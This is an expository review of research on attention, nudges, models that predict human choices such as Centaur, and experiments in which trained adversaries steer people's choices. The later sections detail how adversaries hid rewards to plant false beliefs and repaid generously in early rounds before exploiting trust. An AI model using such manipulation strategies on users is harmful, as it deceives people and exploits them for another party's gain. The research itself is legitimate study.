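Attention is the selection of some information for further thought at the expense of the rest. People can direct it deliberately, as when they search a timetable for a train, but a sudden movement or the sound of their own name across a noisy room captures it involuntarily. Lerman (2026) writes in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that negative information attracts more attention than positive information because overlooking a threat can be catastrophic.

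The best evidence on negative wording comes from the news site Upworthy, which showed different visitors different headlines for the same story to see which drew the most clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these randomised tests. They covered about 105,000 versions of stories, which received more than 370 million views and about 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while positive words lowered it.

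The increase is relative to a low starting click rate of about 1.5 per cent, so one more negative word would produce roughly 35 extra clicks per 100,000 views, or about 3,500 for a story shown ten million times. If the effect compounds, three negative words would raise the click rate by about 7 per cent.

The tests randomised whole headlines, not single words, so headlines with more negative words may have differed in other ways that drew clicks. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of attention, since some readers notice an alarming headline and decide not to open it. The results come from one site with a distinctive style.

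Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are also easier to predict than considered judgements, because they happen more often and differ less from person to person. If so, a system that learns from clicks will learn more about people's impulses than about their considered preferences. The argument is plausible, but Lerman gives no measurement of how much more predictable the fast reactions are.

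People also attend more to items near the top of a list. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, people rated songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. Songs that were popular early rose up the list, attracted more listeners and became more popular still. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones varied widely between identical copies of the experiment, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. A simple rule of attention can therefore produce outcomes that are almost impossible to forecast. Someone who controls the order of the list has less need to forecast them, because they can put the song they want at the top.

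### Heuristics

Many heuristics affect how people respond to a choice that somebody else has arranged. People tend to favour the first option on a list or give extra weight to the first thing they hear, an effect called primacy. Anchoring occurs when an initial number pulls later estimates towards it. Suppose one group of shoppers considers whether a sofa is worth more than £200, and another considers whether it is worth more than £1,000. If the groups then value it at £400 and £800 on average, the £400 gap between their valuations is half the £800 gap between the anchors. A default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, can also affect the choice.

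Loss aversion is the tendency for a loss to matter more than a gain of the same size. It is central to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The theory measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what the person regards as already theirs. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates give these values:

value of a gain of £x = x^0.88

value of a loss of £x = −2.25 × x^0.88

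The exponent makes each extra pound matter a little less than the one before, and the 2.25 makes losses loom larger.

Suppose a game gives a player £100 and then offers a bet on a fair coin. Heads wins another £200, and tails loses the £100. If the player thinks of the £100 as already theirs, prospect theory gives the bet a value of 0.5 × 105.9 − 0.5 × 129.5, or about −11.8. Refusing has a value of 0, so the player refuses. If the game instead offers a choice between a sure £100 and a coin toss for £300 or nothing, no outcome feels like a loss. The toss then has a value of 0.5 × 151.3, or about 75.7, against 57.5 for the sure £100, so the player takes the toss. The two offers are the same, because in both the player can leave with £100 or toss a coin for £300 or nothing. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but with the 1992 estimates this doesn't change either decision.

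Whoever words the offer can therefore influence the player's answer, but only if the player's numbers are close to these. A player who weighs losses less than about 1.84 times as heavily as gains would accept the bet in both versions. The figure of 2.25 is a median from 25 graduate students, so a designer who relied on it would misjudge some players. A designer who could estimate each player's figure from earlier bets would do better.

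Defaults are among the most reliable ways of influencing a choice, but even their effects vary a lot. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that tested a default on 11 groups of participants. The effect was significant in 10 groups, but the largest effect was more than four times the smallest. In a wider review of defaults, 17 per cent of studies found no effect and 3.5 per cent found the opposite of the intended one. In one failure, colonoscopy attendance was 22 per cent lower among patients who received a ready-made appointment than among those who had to book their own.

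Experimenters can find an effective wording before they know why it works. In a test described in *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022), researchers assigned nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers to receive one of 22 kinds of text message about flu vaccination or no message. Every kind increased vaccination, and the most effective told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you". Messages that implied ownership generally did well, perhaps because skipping an injection that is already yours feels like a loss. But in later experiments, the wording also conveyed exclusivity, which accounted for some of its effect.

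### How large and how stable the effects are

Szaszi and his co-authors make the most detailed case against stable rules. They review research on nudges, most of which rely on habits, attention or heuristics. They conclude that nudges have a smaller average effect than researchers have often reported, that effects vary greatly, and that nobody can reliably predict when a nudge will work.

The dispute over the average centres on *The effectiveness of nudging* (2021), in which Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 results from over 200 studies. They found an average effect (Cohen's d) of 0.43, meaning that the difference between people who were nudged and people who weren't was 0.43 times the usual spread between individuals. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person who was nudged ended up ahead of about 67 per cent of those who weren't.

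This average is too high if researchers and journals tend to publish successes and not failures. A small study looks convincing only if it happens to find a large effect, so under publication bias the smallest published studies often report the largest effects. Statisticians can use that pattern to estimate what the missing studies would have found. Three such corrections gave averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 for nudges. In a 2022 reply to Mertens, Maier and colleagues argued that no evidence for nudging remained after adjusting for the bias.

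The two sides are closer than that suggests, because Mertens and colleagues had also calculated an average effect of 0.08 assuming severe publication bias. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many failed studies went unpublished, which the published studies alone can't show.

Records that include failed trials are more informative. Two large American nudge units made all their trials available, published or not. An analysis of 126 of these trials found an average improvement of 8 per cent in the target behaviour, compared with 33.4 per cent in 26 trials from the academic literature. The later removal of an invalid paper reduced the 8 per cent to 6.4. Publication bias may not explain the whole difference, because the units may have tested milder nudges than academics did. Preregistered studies had an average d of 0.23, about half the 0.43 that Mertens and colleagues reported. These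 results suggest that the average nudge works, but much more weakly than the 0.43 implies.

The variation in these effects matters more than the average for anyone who wants to exploit them. Szaszi and his colleagues report that, after correcting for publication bias, 95 per cent of nudges should have effects between −0.92 and 1.08. If the effects follow a bell curve centred on 0.08, about 44 per cent of nudges would push people the wrong way. A program that applied a textbook nudge in a new setting would do little better than chance at pushing people in the intended direction.

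The effects of nudges vary partly because they depend on many factors at once. The effect of a default, for example, can depend on how much people care about the choice, how easily they can change it and how much attention they have to spare. Szaszi and colleagues calculate that eight such factors can combine in 247 ways, and nine in 502. These factors also change over time. A message about animal welfare might affect what people eat today, but it would probably have had less effect a few decades ago, when few people discussed the subject.

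Some of the variation may come from the research itself. When other researchers independently re-analysed data from 100 social and behavioural science studies, all the re-analyses agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 studies. People's behaviour may therefore be somewhat more regular than the spread of published results suggests, but it would still be hard to know in advance which published rule to trust.

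### Whether local regularities are enough

A system that can run its own tests can keep a default in the app where it helps and drop it where it backfires, so it doesn't need a rule that works everywhere. Wide variation might even benefit such a system, because some nudges are then much stronger than average. Szaszi and colleagues make a similar point about well-meaning nudges, which could have large effects at little cost if practitioners knew which to use where. If a system tried 20 nudges from the distribution above and measured each one perfectly, the best would have an expected effect of about 1.03, nearly 13 times the average.

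That figure is almost certainly too high for any one product, because the distribution mixes very different behaviours and settings, and the effects of 20 wordings of one reminder would vary far less. Measurement error also means that even if all 20 wordings were equally good, one would look better than the rest by luck. Duckworth and Milkman warn that the measured effect of the winner in a large test is probably an overestimate for this reason, and recommend adjusting it downwards. A system that doesn't make this correction will keep selecting tricks that have no real effect.

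Testing on each user separately is harder still, because one person supplies few observations. Suppose a particular user responds to 12 per cent of the Spanish app's guilt-inducing reminders and 8 per cent of its ordinary ones. A standard statistical test would need about 880 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take almost five years at one reminder a day. A program that gradually favours the better reminder can act on weaker evidence, but it will often favour the wrong one. A video feed can collect as many observations in six days from someone who watches 300 short clips a day. Local regularities are therefore easier to find in small, frequent choices than in rare ones such as taking out a mortgage.

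The usual way around this problem is to combine the records of similar users, as a learner model does. This helps only if what works on one person helps predict what will work on another, and the evidence for that is weak. Duckworth and Milkman wrote in 2022 that large tests of nudges had yet to reveal much about which treatments work best for whom. Those tests mostly tried a few messages over a month or two, whereas a platform can observe the same people for years. A platform's advantage might be large, but its records would have to show that choosing a message for each person works better than sending everyone the best single message, tested on new choices that weren't used to select the messages.

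Even a real local regularity may not last. The gymgoers took months to settle into a pattern, and a new job or a move across town could disrupt it in a week. A system that tests continuously can detect such a change and learn the new pattern, but it loses some of its influence in the meantime. Whether it still benefits overall depends on how quickly it learns compared with how quickly people change, and none of these studies measured both.

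## How well machine-learning models predict human choices

How much a model can learn about people's choices depends heavily on how many it is trained on. In a 2018 contest, entrants trained models on 210 problems in which people chose between two lotteries, then predicted the average choices in 60 new ones. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* that the winner combined machine learning with psychological theory. An entry with no machine learning came a close second, and the only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th of 20.

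The organisers scored each model by how many people a researcher would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored about 24 and the theory-free entry about 15. The top two entries both drew on a little-known theory called BEAST, which assumes that people respond mainly to average payoffs and to the chance of regretting a choice. On problems without feedback, BEAST itself scored about 15, and the better version of prospect theory about 7.

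### Networks trained on one kind of choice

Several members of the winning team later collected far more data. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between pairs of gambles and paid them according to one of their choices. The dataset, choices13k, has roughly 13,000 such problems. The team analysed 9,831 of them, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset.

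They built a series of models, each making fewer assumptions than the one before. The simplest assumes that people choose by expected value:

value of a gamble = sum of (probability × payoff)

In the next model, a neural network learned from the data how much people value each payoff. It learned that each extra pound matters less than the one before, and that losses and gains count differently, as theorists had proposed. This model agreed with the majority of participants on 81.4 per cent of problems. When the team also let a network learn how people treat probabilities, the figure rose to 82.3 per cent.

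Both models value each gamble on its own, so a coin toss for £50 is worth the same whether the alternative is a sure £20 or a probable loss. The team then trained a network without this restriction, and accuracy rose to 84.8 per cent. People's valuation of a gamble therefore depended on the alternative. The researchers also tested 21 published theories, some of which allow for context, and none predicted the choices better than prospect theory.

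To find out what the unrestricted network had learned, the team looked for problems on which it did much better than the simpler theories. Many offered a choice between a likely loss and a very uncertain alternative. In others, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. The team then built a readable model that mixes two ways of valuing payoffs, one with loss aversion and one without, and two ways of treating probabilities. The mix depends on features of both gambles, such as the largest and smallest payoffs. This model was 84.2 per cent accurate, nearly as good as the unrestricted network.

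On this account, a person's loss aversion depends on the alternative in each choice rather than staying fixed at a number such as 2.25. Someone designing an offer might therefore be able to strengthen or weaken it by changing the alternative. However, the new model's advantage over prospect theory was small for individuals. When the researchers fitted each model to one participant at a time, the average squared error was 0.058 for the new model and 0.063 for prospect theory.

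### Models small enough to read

A recurrent network is much easier to interpret if it is small enough for a person to inspect everything it stores. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) used networks that often had only one to four units, each holding a single number. The Q-learning player with the red and blue boxes needed two units, one for the value of each box.

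The researchers studied three tasks performed by animals and three performed by people. Their tiny networks predicted choices better than every standard model that tracked the same number of values. Nearly 3,900 people took part in the human tasks, which included finding the best of three options when the best one could change. The most accurate networks for people had 5 to 20 units, but those with 2 to 4 also beat the standard models of the same size.

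In the simplest networks, which have one unit, a single number describes how strongly the player prefers one of two options. To interpret the network, the researchers can plot how much that preference changes after a prize. In a simple one-value learner with a fixed learning rate, the change shrinks linearly as the preference grows, so a curve shows that the learning rate varies with the strength of the preference. The team found that learning rates did vary in this way and that the tendency to repeat a choice also depended on the current preference, two operating rules that standard models had missed.

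The networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices from one individual to predict better than the standard models. Because people in experiments rarely make that many, the researchers first trained a large network on everyone's choices and then trained a small network for each individual to match the large network's predictions. For one mouse, this reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350. A model of one viewer's responses to a video feed would probably need more data, because video clips differ in many more ways than the options in these tasks.

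A language model can also write readable models as computer code. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes one such system, GeCCo, developed by Rmus and colleagues. It reports that GeCCo's programs matched or beat Centaur, a much larger model of human choice, and the best models psychologists had written by hand. A researcher can edit one line of such a program and see which predictions change.

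Explanations in ordinary language are harder to interpret. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), researchers trained a language model to reason in words about problems from choices13k, then counted the psychological mechanisms in its reasoning. Expected value appeared in its reasoning about 6,495 problems. But the instructions for labelling the mechanisms specified established psychological terms, so the count was unlikely to reveal a rule that psychologists had not already named.

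### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a behavioural foundation model meant to predict people's choices in any experiment that a researcher can describe in words. To build it, the team first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each participant's whole session as text, including the instructions and what the participant saw, chose and received in each round.

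The researchers then built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They left these parameters unchanged and trained small additions called low-rank adapters. If part of a model multiplies its input by a 1,000 by 1,000 table of numbers, an adapter can add to that table the product of a 1,000 by 8 table and an 8 by 1,000 table. This requires 16,000 new numbers instead of a million. Centaur's adapters came to 0.15 per cent of the original model's size.

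Training adjusted the adapters to lower the negative log-likelihood of each participant's choices, given everything earlier in the session. The loss included only the words that recorded those choices, so predicting the instructions better did not lower it.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for a collection of 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics. This means the models assigned geometric mean probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent, respectively, to the choices people made. Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one experiment. Llama came close to the specialised models without fine-tuning on the experiments, which suggests that much of Centaur's predictive ability came from Llama's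 training on ordinary text.

The comparison is somewhat biased in Centaur's favour. Each specialised model used one set of parameters for all participants, but Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately. Centaur can adapt to individuals during a session because it receives their earlier choices. A specialised model with a learning rate fitted to each participant might have closed some of the gap.

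Binz and his co-authors also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar treasure-hunting task with magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model scored 0.61, where lower is better. Another experiment had three options in a task that the training data included only with two. Centaur scored 0.42. The specialised model scored 0.98, little better than the 1.10 for random guessing, but the researchers had fitted that model's parameters to the two-option version. Centaur also predicted answers to logical reasoning questions better than Llama did, although the training data contained no experiments on logical reasoning.

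In 2026 the group released a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* to compare language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training made the models worse at predicting human responses in all three model families tested. The average difference was small (a Cohen's d of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions), but within the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in the latest. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite the human biases a model picks up from text. A chatbot that reasons better than its predecessor may therefore be worse at predicting human choices.

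### Whether the predictions rest on a shortcut

People often repeat themselves, so a model can predict their choices well without learning anything about the task. Suppose a game has a red box that usually pays for the first 50 rounds and a blue box that usually pays for the next 50. A player opens red for 55 rounds, notices the change and opens blue for the last 45. A repetition model, which always predicts with 99 per cent confidence that the player will repeat the previous choice, is correct for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. Its negative log-likelihood is about 0.06 per choice, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

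The repetition model's predictions are the same whether the player wins or loses, so it would be useless for deciding when to give prizes. If it plays the game by itself, it picks a box at random and stays with it for about 100 rounds on average, regardless of which box is giving prizes.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argued that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns of this kind in the order of people's choices. They tested the original model after removing either the task description or the participant's earlier choices. Centaur still beat specialised models without the task description. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were removed.

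Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran three versions of this test on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. When they deleted everything except the participant's key presses, Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four. It beat them on all four when Liu and Ding removed only the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't understand the instructions.

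The results from the changed instructions are weaker evidence than they seem. In one task, participants decided whether to plant trees in two gardens. Even without the instructions, the record of each round included a description of the tree, the participant's key press and the points it earned. A model could work out most of the task from that. The instruction to choose J is also a poor test. Centaur is meant to predict what participants do, and the record showed that they clearly weren't following that instruction, so a good predictor should ignore it. Centaur did predict better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

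The result from key presses alone is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a handful of tasks. In August 2026, Oh and Gobet published a broader test. They trained their own models on Psych-101, all much smaller than Centaur, and divided the text into four kinds of information: the instructions, the stimuli (what the participant saw), the feedback after each choice and the history of choices. They then removed information in stages across 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's predictive ability survived:

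R = (ln k − score with altered text) / (ln k − score with full text)

The scores are negative log-likelihoods, k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for guessing. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance. The last column below shows what each average would mean in a two-option task, where guessing scores 0.69, if the model scored 0.44 with the full text.

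| Text given to the model | Average R | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Stimuli and feedback replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Choice history only | −0.26 | 0.76 |

Removing the instructions reduced performance only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found. Masking the stimuli and feedback accounted for 75.7 per cent of the total loss. The models had already fallen below chance by that stage, before Oh and Gobet removed the remaining sentences around each choice, so the other 24.3 per cent doesn't represent ability that the models had kept.

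Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier rounds in two experiments. In one, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and each set was unrelated to the last. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions. In the other, people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Shuffling changed the predictions in this experiment, as expected if the models use order only where it carries information.

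These results count strongly against the idea that the models succeed by reading choice history alone. They don't show how much a model could learn from choice history alone. A model that had only lost information could assign equal probabilities and score 0.69. Scoring worse than that requires confident wrong predictions, which are likely due to covariate shift, since the models were never trained on text with the details blanked out. Oh and Gobet could measure how much choice history contributes by itself by training a new model on choice histories only.

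Oh and Gobet confirm that history alone is enough on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but find that it isn't enough on average across the 27 experiments. They didn't run their test on Centaur, though their models used the same data and a very similar training method.

### Predicting choices and producing behaviour

All the scores above measure predictive performance, because the model gets the participant's real choices up to the round it has to predict. Good generative performance is harder to achieve. The model plays the whole game and its own choices become the history, so a small early error can affect everything that follows.

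Namazova and colleagues tested both prediction and unaided play on three tasks. The first was a reversal task like the game with red and blue boxes. The better option gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent, until they swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did. But when it played the game unaided, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the original option to the end, and in others it seemed to switch at random. Llama's unaided play was closer to the expected pattern.

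The choices in this test came from a simulated learner, not from people. The learner used the same updating rule as Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.5. The failure is still informative because people reverse their choices a few rounds after such a swap, and Centaur's training data included reversal tasks.

The second task measures whether people explore more when exploring is more useful. After four rounds of instructed choices, participants get either one free choice or six. People with six are more willing to try an option they know little about, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Namazova and her co-authors found that Centaur predicted participants' choices about as well as a specialised model. When it played on its own, however, it didn't reproduce this effect or improve over the six free choices as people do.

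This result conflicts with that of Binz and colleagues, who had run Centaur unaided on the same type of task and found that it explored much as people do. It also earned 54.1 points on average, close to the 52.8 that people earned. Similar earnings don't show that Centaur explores like people, because a program can reach a human total through a different sequence of choices. To measure exploration, Binz's team estimated how much extra value each player placed on information, while Namazova's team tracked how often players chose the better option in each round. Someone would have to apply both measures to the same simulated games to resolve the disagreement.

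In the third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, such as matching by colour, and must notice when it changes. Centaur was not trained on this task. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and behaved more like people. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking with an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

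Simulating human choices poorly is a much bigger problem for a system that plans a long sequence in advance, or practises on simulated people before interacting with real ones, than for a system that observes a person and predicts only their next response. The latter can keep correcting its predictions using the person's real choices.

### Which rules the models have learned

A model has learned an operating rule, and not merely fitted its data, if its predictions stay accurate when circumstances change in ways the rule covers. The effect of context on risky choice passes this test fairly well. Peterson and colleagues found it in problems they had kept out of the training data, and again in 1,000 further problems with new participants. They could also write down most of the effect in a form others can check. But all the evidence concerns choices between two gambles.

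The tiny networks' rules have similar support within simple learning tasks. Ji-An and colleagues found that networks trained on different parts of an animal's choice record made consistent predictions, and that a two-unit network reproduced how monkeys' choices changed around a reversal. Centaur has fitted choices in reversal-learning tasks without reliably learning the rule that links a run of missing rewards to a switch.

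Even so, Centaur has picked up some rules that nobody gave it. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who varied in reliability, had rated each one positively. Binz and his co-authors used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices. The explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the formula scored 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5.

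They then examined choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. A new formula that blended the two heuristics, instead of using the second only for ties, scored 71.7. Centaur had therefore captured a regularity that the researchers could state in a sentence. But they developed and tested the new formula on the same small group of participants, so it needs a test on new people.

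Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raise broader objections in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They argue that Binz's team never severely tested the model on the effects that matter to psychological theory, and that it lacks basic limits of human cognition. A person who hears 50 digits once will forget most of them, but nothing in a language model's design imposes that limit. They say that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways. They also point out that successful prediction is not explanation. A company that wants to sell more biscuits may not care about explanation, but it should care about the missing limits, because they make the model most likely to fail in situations its training data didn't cover.

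The evidence on unfamiliar situations is mixed. Fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data. Oh and Gobet compared their 14 fine-tuned models with the best language model in their study that had no such training. All 14 outperformed it on the kinds of experiment they had trained on, but only three did on 18 new experiments. Many of the 14 were much smaller than that model, which makes the comparison harsh, but the result still suggests that much of what fine-tuning adds is specific to the experiments in the training data.

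Predicting particular people is harder still. Binz and colleagues gave language models facts about each participant in Psych-201, including age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, psychiatric diagnoses and questionnaire results. These facts had almost no effect on predictions of that person's choices (d from −0.02 to 0.02). The participant's earlier choices in the session may already have conveyed whatever the facts could add. Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same person from one experiment to another, so researchers cannot yet use them to test whether a person's habits in a gambling task predict how that person learns, remembers or reasons in other tasks.

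## Experiments in which a model steers people's choices

To test whether a model that predicts people's choices can also steer them, researchers must let it control part of what people experience and see whether their behavior changes. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan did this with three simple computer games in their 2020 paper, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

### Training an adversary on a simulated person

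The researchers trained the adversary on a simulated person because an adversary that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than people can give it. For the first game, they trained it for up to 900,000 steps. If a person had made a choice at every step, taking one second each time, the training would have lasted more than ten days without a break, and the researchers compared 18 versions.

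To build the simulation, the researchers trained a learner model, a recurrent network with at most ten units, on records of people playing each game with no adversary present. In each round, the network receives the player's last choice, the reward that followed and what is now on the screen, and predicts the probability of each possible next choice.

The researchers then froze the learner model so that the next stage of training could not make it less faithful to the human records. The adversary played against this simulated person repeatedly. In each round, it received the learner's internal summary of the game so far and decided what to reward or show, and the learner made a choice. The adversary scored when that choice suited its objective. Because training maximised the total score over a whole game, the adversary could learn to make moves that gave worse results at first but better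 ones later.

Finally, new people played, and the learner model tracked their choices instead of simulating them. After each choice, it updated its summary and passed this to the adversary, which set up the next round. This kind of adversary is closed-loop because it reacts to what the person does. For one game, the team instead trained an open-loop adversary on a simulated person, without ever showing it how any player responded.

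### Hiding rewards in a two-option game

In the first game, the player chose between two squares, one on each side of the screen, 100 times. A smiley face meant the choice had earned a cent, and a sad face meant it had earned nothing. The adversary tried to get the player to choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It couldn't assign more rewards to the target, because each square had to get exactly 25. Before every choice, it could put a reward behind either square, both or neither. The player saw only what was behind the square they picked.

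The researchers built the learner model from the records of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

The adversary did this by controlling which rewards the players found. If it places all 25 of the target's rewards in rounds when the player has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the target, the player will find about 20 of them. If it places the other square's 25 rewards in rounds when the player has only a 20 per cent chance of choosing that square, the player will find about 5. Both sets of rewards can be in the same rounds, since both squares can hold a reward at once.

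The player has now found 25 rewards, 20 of them behind the target. If they chose the target 70 times in all, about 29 per cent of those choices were rewarded, compared with about 17 per cent of their choices of the other square. Anyone who assumed that the odds were fixed would conclude that the target was better. The operating rule here is that people return to choices that have been rewarded. By following it, this player finds about as many rewards as they would by clicking at random, but they are left with a false belief about the squares.

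The strategy only works on a player who already leans towards the target, because a player with no preference would find 12 or 13 rewards behind each square. In simulated games, the adversary first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once the simulated player had settled there, the adversary put rewards behind the other square, where the player would probably miss them. It also rewarded the target less often, which was enough to keep the player there, and saved the rest. If the player strayed, the adversary rewarded the target frequently again for a while.

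One simulated player tended to try the other square, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary exploited this by putting a reward behind the other square right after each unsuccessful visit.

Dezfouli and his co-authors also trained an adversary on Q-learners, and it got them to choose the target 73 per cent of the time with a different plan. In the first half of the game, it gave the target a few rewards and the other square none, which was enough to keep the Q-learner's chance of choosing the target at around 70 to 80 per cent. Towards the end, it used up the other square's rewards and rewarded the target more often to cancel their effect.

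When the researchers swapped the two adversaries, most of the effect disappeared. The one built for people got simulated Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2 per cent of the time, and the one built for Q-learners got simulated people to choose it 58.1 per cent of the time. The success of the adversary built for people therefore depended on regularities in how people learn that the Q-learning model didn't share. The swap also suggests that an inaccurate model of a person is of little use for steering them. But according to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, both swapped tests used learner models, so the adversary built for Q-learners might have done better or worse with real players.

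### Causing mistakes and building trust

The second game tests how well people can hold back a repeated response. Over 350 quick rounds, players press the space bar for a "go" image, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a "no-go" image, such as a blue triangle. Only 10 per cent of the images, 35 in all, are no-go. The adversary could control only when these appeared, and it was open-loop, so it couldn't react when a player's attention slipped.

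The researchers trained the learner model on 770 people and tested the adversary on 139. Players made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary ordered the images, compared with 9.5 when the no-go images came at random. That is 23 per cent more errors, but the error rate rose only from about 2.7 to 3.3 per cent of rounds. The researchers consider any significant change an achievement in such a simple task, which is fair, given that the adversary could change only the order of the images.

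The adversary moved no-go images towards the end of the session, when people in the training data were more likely to press the bar by mistake. It didn't put them all there, probably because a cluster of no-go images would have made players more alert.

The analysis left out anyone in either condition who made 32 or more errors. This excluded about a quarter of the people who played the random version, so the result doesn't apply to the least careful players. It may also have hidden part of the effect, because any player the adversary pushed from 31 errors to 32 would have dropped out of the average.

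In the third game, the adversary had to win people's trust. At the start of each of ten rounds, a person playing the investor received 20 units, each worth a cent, and could hand any number of them to the adversary, which played the trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary sent back 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tripled sum.

The team trained the learner model on the choices of 232 people who had faced random repayments. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment. The team then used the model to train one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. They tested the first on 209 people and the second on 155.

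The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously at first, much less later, and nothing in the last round. For example, suppose a cautious investor hands over 4 units in the first round. The trustee receives 12 and sends back 9, so the investor ends the round with 25, which is 5 more than if they had kept everything. If this persuades them to hand over 16 units in the next round, the trustee receives 48. It can then send back 12, leaving the investor with 16, and keep 36, which is four times the 9 units it gave up in the first round.

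The fairness-seeking adversary also had to encourage investment. If an investor hands over 4 units and keeps 16, the trustee receives only 12, so the investor is ahead even if the trustee sends nothing back. Equal earnings are possible in a round only if the investor invests at least 5 units. The adversary therefore made high repayments in the early rounds, which temporarily widened the gap, and then balanced the totals once investments had risen. Its score depended only on the gap at the end of the game, so the wider gap in earlier rounds did not count against it.

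Both adversaries met their objectives. The first earned significantly more than either the random or the fair trustee, and the second ended with a significantly smaller gap than the other two. But neither result isolates the effect of steering. A random trustee sends back half of what it receives on average, so another trustee could earn more by keeping more, without changing anyone's investments. A trustee that always repaid the same modest share would have been a better comparison. The rise in investments under the fair adversary is more direct evidence that it changed people's choices.

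### The Choice Engineering Competition

The two-square game came from the Choice Engineering Competition, which tested many other ways of steering people under the same rules. Dan and Loewenstein announced the competition in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to find out whether mathematical models can influence choices more effectively than psychological principles. They called the use of such models choice engineering, to distinguish it from choice architecture, which relies on psychological principles.

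A choice architect might rely on primacy and put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other square's at the end. A choice engineer would use a model of the player to search roughly 6 × 10^46 possible schedules for the best one. In simulations with a Q-learner, the primacy schedule produced 55 per cent target choices and the engineered one 64 per cent. As with the swapped adversaries, this advantage depended on having an accurate model. A schedule that the organisers had engineered for a different model of the player produced only 53 per cent. Programs that reacted to the Q-learner's choices reached 70 per cent with the right model and 52 per cent with the wrong one.

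The competition had two tracks. In the static track, entrants submitted a fixed schedule used for every player. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could respond to each choice. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people and assigned more players to the entries that were doing well.

One of the models that entrants could use was CATIE, which stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. The contingent average is an option's average payoff in earlier rounds that followed the same recent run of outcomes. Suppose the last two rounds brought a win and then a loss. If the red box paid three times out of four after earlier runs like this, and the blue box paid once in four, the simulated player favours red, even if blue has paid more often overall. The simulated player also sometimes follows an upward or downward trend in payoffs, repeats its last choice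 or tries an option at random.

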